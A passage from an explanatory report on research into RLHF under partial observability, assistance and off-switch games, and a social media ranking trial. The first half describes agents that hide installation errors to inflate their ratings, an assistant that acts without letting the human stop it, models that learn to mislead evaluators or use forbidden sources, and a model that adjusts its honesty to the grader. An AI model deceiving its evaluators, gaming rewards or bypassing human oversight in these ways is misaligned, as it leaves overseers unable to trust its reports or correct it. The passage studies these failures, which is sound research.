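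The central theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, if one policy is best according to RLHF but not in truth, and another is best in truth but not according to RLHF, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

The proof is short. For any sequence, the believed return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, because at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over everything a policy does gives:

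apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The RLHF policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy with lower true value is overjustification.

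In the CUDA example with even odds, the left side is 0 for logging and 1.5 for hiding, and the difference is entirely overestimation. When the installation is unlikely to work, stopping has an underestimation error of 5.4 and attempting it anyway has none, so the attempt is a case of overjustification.

The theorem does not establish how often RLHF goes wrong or how much harm follows. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it as an inequality in which the evaluators' net overestimation must grow by at least as much as the true value lost. In the CUDA example, overestimation grows by 1.5 while the loss is 0.5. Lang and colleagues' definition of "deception" does not require intent, only that the AI systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

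In the reverse of the CUDA case, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can choose to produce a verbose log, which the human finds annoying. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. If success and failure are equally likely, installing quietly is worth 2 points on average and installing verbosely 1.5.

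Silence in the log could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried to install it. If the human gives a quiet success a probability of t, they value a silent log at 5t. When t is below 0.3, RLHF selects the verbose log, which is overjustification. When t is above 0.3, it selects stopping after Python and letting the human assume the rest. RLHF never selects the quiet installation, which is best, whatever the value of t, because stopping always produces a silent log, while a quiet installation sometimes produces a visible failure.

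### What feedback can still reveal

Standard RLHF uses the wrong model of the human, so a natural remedy is to give it the right one. Lang and colleagues work out what a program could learn if it knew the human's beliefs exactly. The human's comparisons would reveal the believed return of every record, up to a constant. Each believed return is an average of true returns with known weights, so the program would have a set of linear equations to solve for the true returns.

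Sometimes the equations have a single solution. Otherwise there is what the paper calls *ambiguity*, written ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the matrix of beliefs and Γ is the matrix that adds up rewards into returns. A change to the returns belongs to the ambiguity if some set of rewards could produce it and it leaves every believed return the same.

The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If the human thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average reward. The true reward is 10 in each case, but the human would make the same choices if the reward were 0 for success with honest logging and 20 for success with hiding. A program that inferred the rewards of 0 and 20 would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the human's beliefs.

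The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Unambiguous logs determine the value of stopping, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the average. The paper proves that in such cases, small mistakes about the human's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns.

Lang and colleagues tried the remedy in a small simulation with a synthetic human:

| Task and chance of success | Human's reading of the ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with beliefs modeled |
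| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides failures | Hides failures |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries anyway, with logging | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly (best) |

Modeling the human's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. The method failed in the first case because of the ambiguity. The second case was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the method's success there to luck. Only the two NumPy cases therefore support the method, and in those the program received the synthetic human's exact choice probabilities, which no developer would have.

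### How much depends on the assumptions

The human in these proofs averages over every possible course of events and makes only random errors when choosing. Real people don't behave like this, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic, so they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the proofs.

They also give an example that assumes almost nothing about how the human chooses. An agent has three options. A and B are equally poor and C is better, but B and C look identical to the human, and an agent that tries for C sometimes ends up with A. If the human's choices favor how B and C look, RLHF picks B, because trying for C sometimes produces A. If they favor how A looks, RLHF picks A, so no pattern of preferences leads it to C.

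I find no gap in this as a defense of the negative results, but it doesn't support the remedy, which requires real feedback to follow the formula closely.

 

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped which text people had said they preferred, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. If evaluators accept preferences they never expressed, a program that infers exact returns from their choices may be fitting noise.

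The remedy also requires knowing the human's beliefs, but nobody can write down the probabilities a person assigns to everything that might have happened on a computer. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or whether a proof is correct. A belief is then an estimate of how strongly each feature is present. This approach also covers a human who sees everything but doesn't understand enough of it, such as someone reading a proof beyond their ability.

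The program's features don't have to match the human's exactly either, as long as they translate linearly into the human's in a way that fits the human's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is entirely theoretical.

The gap between apparent and true value would also close if the human knew the AI's policy and reasoned perfectly. Someone who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides failures would conclude from a log showing only the driver that CUDA had failed, and so would not overrate hiding. But the policy keeps changing during training, so the human's beliefs would have to change with it.

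### When the AI shares the human's goals

In an assistance game the AI pursues the human's actual reward instead of the human's approval, which removes the motive for hiding errors in the CUDA example. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) shows this with a similar case. An assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it does not. With even odds and no log, the human should decline and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, for an expected value of 0.5, so the best assistant reveals its errors.

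Even an assistant that shares the human's goals may withhold information. Emmons and colleagues define an action as *interfering with observations* if it tells the human less than another available action with the same effects. They prove that in some games every optimal solution includes such actions. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If the assistant has no other way to communicate, its best action is to leave the incompatible versions off the list.

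This seems to contradict a classic result in decision theory, that extra information never hurts a rational decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at whole policies. A human who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that when whole policies are considered, there is always an optimal solution without interference. They also prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information or can freely tell the human everything it knows. Real communication takes time and people misunderstand it, so the researchers still expect interference to matter in practice.

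Two further incentives arise when the human is less than ideal. If people pick what they like best at the moment, an assistant may change which options they see to learn about their preferences. If people make random errors, an assistant may simplify their choice. In the paper's example, a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, and a summary says only which setting is better. Under the paper's model of human error, the summary yields about 3.93 points on average and the manual about 3.86. This small advantage depends on the model's assumption that people choose less reliably when the stakes are small.

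Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, apply partial observability to the earlier result that an AI unsure of what a human wants will let the human switch it off. In their main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

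| | Older code | Newer code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. When asked, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goals, the best assistant sometimes acts without giving the human a chance to stop it.

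The original result still holds when the assistant knows nothing useful that the human does not, or can tell the human everything it has observed. In those cases, some optimal solution has the assistant always defer. Between these extremes, obvious fixes can make the assistant defer less often. Garber and colleagues prove this for giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, and giving the assistant a limited channel for sending messages.

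These policies maximize the human's payoff by construction, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. This matters because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the AI's objective is wrong. The theorems show that uncertainty about human preferences is not enough to guarantee deference, but they do not show how often deference fails. The games last one round and asking does not reduce the payoff, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether such examples are common in the real world.

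Scott Emmons, who co-wrote all three papers, combined their results in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*. Emmons has since joined Google DeepMind as a safety researcher, according to Foresight Institute's *Scott Emmons*.

### Do language models learn to mislead their evaluators?

The RLHF theorem describes an ideal training process with unlimited data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested RLHF in practice by measuring how accurately people judged a model's work before and after training. Evaluators with limited time or expertise came to overestimate the model's performance on both question answering and programming. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators had written. Earlier experiments had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit, but this one used ordinary RLHF, so it is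 much better evidence about real training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar case in which ratings rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses earned the top rating, a 48 percent increase. In a marketplace scenario, all four kinds of misleading language tracked became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8 percent and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 4.1 percent. Both experiments fit deceptive inflation, although they compare a model with the same model before RLHF, while the formal definition compares it with the best possible policy.

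If the problem comes from what evaluators cannot see, showing them more should help. *RLHS* (2025) tests this by collecting feedback after evaluators have seen a simulation of the consequences of the AI's advice. Models trained this way did better than the original models and models trained with ordinary RLHF, including on tasks outside the training domain.

More recent experiments concern agents, whose work is harder to inspect. Li and colleagues trained three small open models on search tasks and rewarded them only for the final result. The models went from using a forbidden source of answers on under 1 percent of tasks to using it on nearly all of them.

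*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines models from the lineage of OpenAI's o3, saved earlier and later in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained some copies to believe that the grader rewards honesty and others to believe that it rewards finishing the task. The belief had little effect on how often the earlier model broke a promise or falsified a log, but a much larger effect on the later one. The agent in Lang and colleagues' proof needs no beliefs about its evaluator, because training reinforces whatever looks good. The later o3 model seems to adjust its honesty to what it believes the grader rewards, so its good behavior under one grader is weak evidence of how it would behave under another.

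## A field experiment on social media ranking

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time, but engagement is only a proxy for what people value. A ranking program that maximizes engagement is therefore an everyday example of the problem CHAI studies in more capable AI, where a machine is good at pursuing the wrong objective.

In an experiment at Northwestern University (2026), an engagement-based feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before an election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Users of the engagement-based feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

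Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, created the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to test alternative ways of ranking social media posts. Its main target was *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and toward the other. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40, about the average in Stray's trial. Two people can disagree about taxes and still have a small gap. Several of the alternatives relied on *bridging content*, posts that people on both sides value or that show traits such as curiosity and compassion.

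### From contest to trial

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (January 2024), offered $60,000 in prizes for programs that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Twenty-one teams entered. The organizers' Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement lists eight finalists, but *GenAI Lab team makes the finals of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published by QUT GenAI Lab, which had a team in the finals, gives nine. Eight is probably right, since the organizers name every team. One finalist, Jana Lasser, proposed warning people to stop scrolling when there were no good posts left to show them.

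Outsiders can rarely test such ideas, because the companies control the ranking. But a feed viewed on the web passes through the user's browser, and the user can agree to install software that changes it there. Stray's team built a Chrome extension that sent the first few dozen posts in a feed to the team's server and displayed the version that came back. The server waited half a second before responding to everyone, including the control group, so that differences in loading speed could not explain the results. The extension could not change feeds in phone apps, and it left advertisements in place.

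The organizers had planned to test up to five winners for four months, starting in June 2024. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, they had budgeted $20 to recruit each participant, but social media advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation. They turned to market research firms, and more than 250,000 people started the screening survey. The schedule slipped by two months, and the project cost almost $1 million, including over $400,000 for software. The team could afford to test only three contest entries. It also chose two rankers based on text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online harms. Jigsaw helped pay for testing these two.

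### The five rankers

| Ranker | Chosen by | What it does to the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Research team | Moves up posts and comments that show reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect, shared interests or personal experience |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Research team | Also moves down insults, threats, scapegoating, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Contest judges | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes |
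| Diverse Approval | Contest judges | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that both parties' supporters should value |
| Add News | Contest judges | Adds posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 percent of the feed |

Challenging Stereotypes looked for posts such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. For Diverse Approval, a language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both, so one that Democrats would love (5) and Republicans would dislike (2) did not qualify.

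These rankers also rely on proxy measures. The team did not systematically check the language model's scores against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats. It also had to drop a Jigsaw classifier for "nuance" because it responded mostly to comment length. In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026) listed the project's reliance on toxicity scores among its difficulties.

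### How the trial worked

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for 9,386 American adults who used at least one of the three platforms on a desktop computer. The extension assigned people at random, one-seventh to each ranker and two-sevenths to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. Each ranker had between 1,312 and 1,444 users, and the control group had 2,729. These counts include about 320 people who kept the extension for a week but didn't complete the first survey.

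Participants answered surveys when they signed up, in the week before the November 2024 election, and shortly before the January 2025 inauguration. The researchers compared changes over time in the control group with changes among the other participants. For example, if the average thermometer gap had risen by 1 point in the control group and fallen by half a point among the others, the estimated effect would have been −1.5 points. The team registered ten primary outcomes before the first ranker started (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) and committed to pooling all five rankers in its main analysis.

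The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and Stray and colleagues describe it as lasting six months. The surveys measure the effect of about three to four months of different ranking, because no participant had a changed feed for the full six months before the final survey. The two Jigsaw-based rankers started on September 6, and the contest winners started in early October on X and Reddit and on October 21 on Facebook.

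### What changed

Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all the rankers combined, on an index that includes the thermometer and questions about having friends in each party. The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the drop would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. About half of the drop came from warmer feelings toward the other party and half from cooler feelings toward people's own party.

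User experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, as measured by questions such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Even Add News, designed to increase knowledge, did not do so. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly.

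In the table, an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level:

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
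| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Pooled, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The pooled figures for time probably describe only the two Jigsaw-based rankers. They match the paper's separate estimate for those two almost to the third decimal place, while a simple average of all five rankers on X would be about +0.13 minutes. This is likely because the statistical model compares people who share a start date, and the researchers gave the control group the same start date as the Jigsaw-based rankers.

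This matters for the paper's most commercially interesting claim, that a platform can reduce polarization without losing engagement. The claim still looks reasonable for the two rankers that reduced polarization significantly. Under each of them, total time on the three sites fell by less than 0.1 minutes a day, from an average of about 8.5. But the estimates are imprecise and are compatible with a loss of about 4 percent.

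### Is the effect real?

If the rankers had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, a 5 percent threshold would give a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organizers promised in *Dependent Variables*, a plan from April 2024, to "control for multiple comparisons" on the primary outcomes. Neither the registration nor the paper mentions such a correction. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, would require a p-value below 0.005. The polarization result, with a p-value of about 0.02, would fail, while the worsening of user experience, at about 0.002, would pass.

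Stray and colleagues count time on the platforms as a third significant outcome, but the registered measure was total time across all three platforms, which did not change significantly at the 5 percent level. By that standard, two primary outcomes changed significantly, one of them in the wrong direction. The 1.5-point change on the thermometer also narrowly misses significance on its own (p ≈ 0.06).

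A small effect on polarization still seems more likely than none, though this trial alone does not settle the question. Polarization was the main target of four of the five rankers, and the estimates for all five are in the same direction. However, the rankers share a control group, so this is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

The experiment cannot show which ranker is best. The organizers had planned for enough people to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations per ranker, nearly four times the pooled effect they found. A single ranker needed an estimate of at least about 0.033 to reach significance, so chance probably raised the estimates for the two that did. The results for the unsuccessful rankers are uncertain too. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas, calls the evidence for moving up civil posts alone "a single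 null result". That is accurate, but the result is also compatible with a benefit as large as that of either successful ranker.

### Who stayed, and who paid

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week and entered the analysis, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. If a ranker had driven away the angriest users, the rest would look less polarized even if nobody had changed. The new rankers can't have caused the early departures, because everyone kept the normal ranking for at least 14 days after signing up. Among those who stayed, people with and without a new ranker answered follow-up surveys at almost the same rate, about 53 percent.

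The comparison therefore seems fair, but the participants were unusual. They did at least 30 percent of their social media use on desktop computers and let researchers record their feeds for a small payment. About 62 percent were Democrats or leaned that way. This imbalance seems to matter little, as the estimated fall in polarization was 0.026 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.032 for everyone else. Excluding everyone who had used X before the trial shrinks the effect to 0.015, which is no longer significant. Excluding only people who used X for more than five minutes a week keeps it at 0.027, so it is unclear how much the result depends on X.

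Jigsaw helped fund the experiment and built the classifiers behind one of the two successful rankers. Some of its employees co-wrote the paper, and the authors declared no competing interests. Registration limited the team's freedom to select favorable results, and the other successful ranker, Add News, did not use Jigsaw's classifiers.

### A small effect on many people

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small. They reply mainly that a platform could apply a ranker to all its users and leave it running. Other ways of reducing polarization, such as a conversation or a quiz, move the thermometer by an average of 5.4 points, but most are one-time interventions whose effects fade. Stray calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding" in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The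 trial supports only the weaker claim that an effect was present after three to four months, and nobody surveyed the participants again after the rankers stopped.

The team also expects a ranker to have a larger effect if a platform adopts it, because it would then reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, similarly argues that ranking teaches people what to post and so gradually changes what is available to everyone. A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users cannot measure this. But the same incentive could lead people who want attention to write posts that a classifier scores as compassionate but that are no less divisive.

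### Other experiments

Earlier experiments with Meta during the 2020 election found no effect on polarization from chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Stray attributes the difference to the algorithms, since none of those changes selected for bridging content. That is plausible, but the earlier experiments could also have missed an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations.

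The closest positive result comes from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, which *Science* published in 2025. They also used a browser extension. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and showed 1,256 users more or fewer of them. Users' feelings toward the other party shifted by about two points on the thermometer.

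Stray and colleagues found a 1.5-point drop in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, about half of which came from warmer feelings toward the other party. They present this as similar to Piccardi's result, which they put at 2.1 points, but Piccardi measured only feelings toward the other party. On that measure, their effect was probably less than one point. Both effects are in the same direction and suggest that showing people less hostile content helps.

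Removing hostile content can also harm users' mental health, however. Three members of Stray's core team ran a separate six-week experiment on the same three platforms, with an extension that hid toxic posts entirely. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, report that symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among the 664 participants, and that loneliness also rose. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect, so the harm probably came from losing the toxic posts in particular, many of which were from people's own social and political circles. Stray's trial, which moved toxic posts down but left them available to anyone who scrolled far enough, found no effect on well-being.

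### After the trial

Some of Stray's team went on to build ranking tools for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using the resulting feed, MySky, by the end of August 2026. MySky scores posts for constructiveness with methods based on Jigsaw's classifiers, and users set a slider to decide how much weight this score gets relative to predicted engagement. Some people clearly want such a feed, but because they chose it themselves, its popularity cannot show whether it makes them less polarized.

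The large platforms have meanwhile moved toward video. Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) cites Meta figures that put content from friends or followed accounts at only 17 percent of time spent on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to recommended video. The rankers in Stray's trial relied on text and did not move uncaptioned photos and videos.
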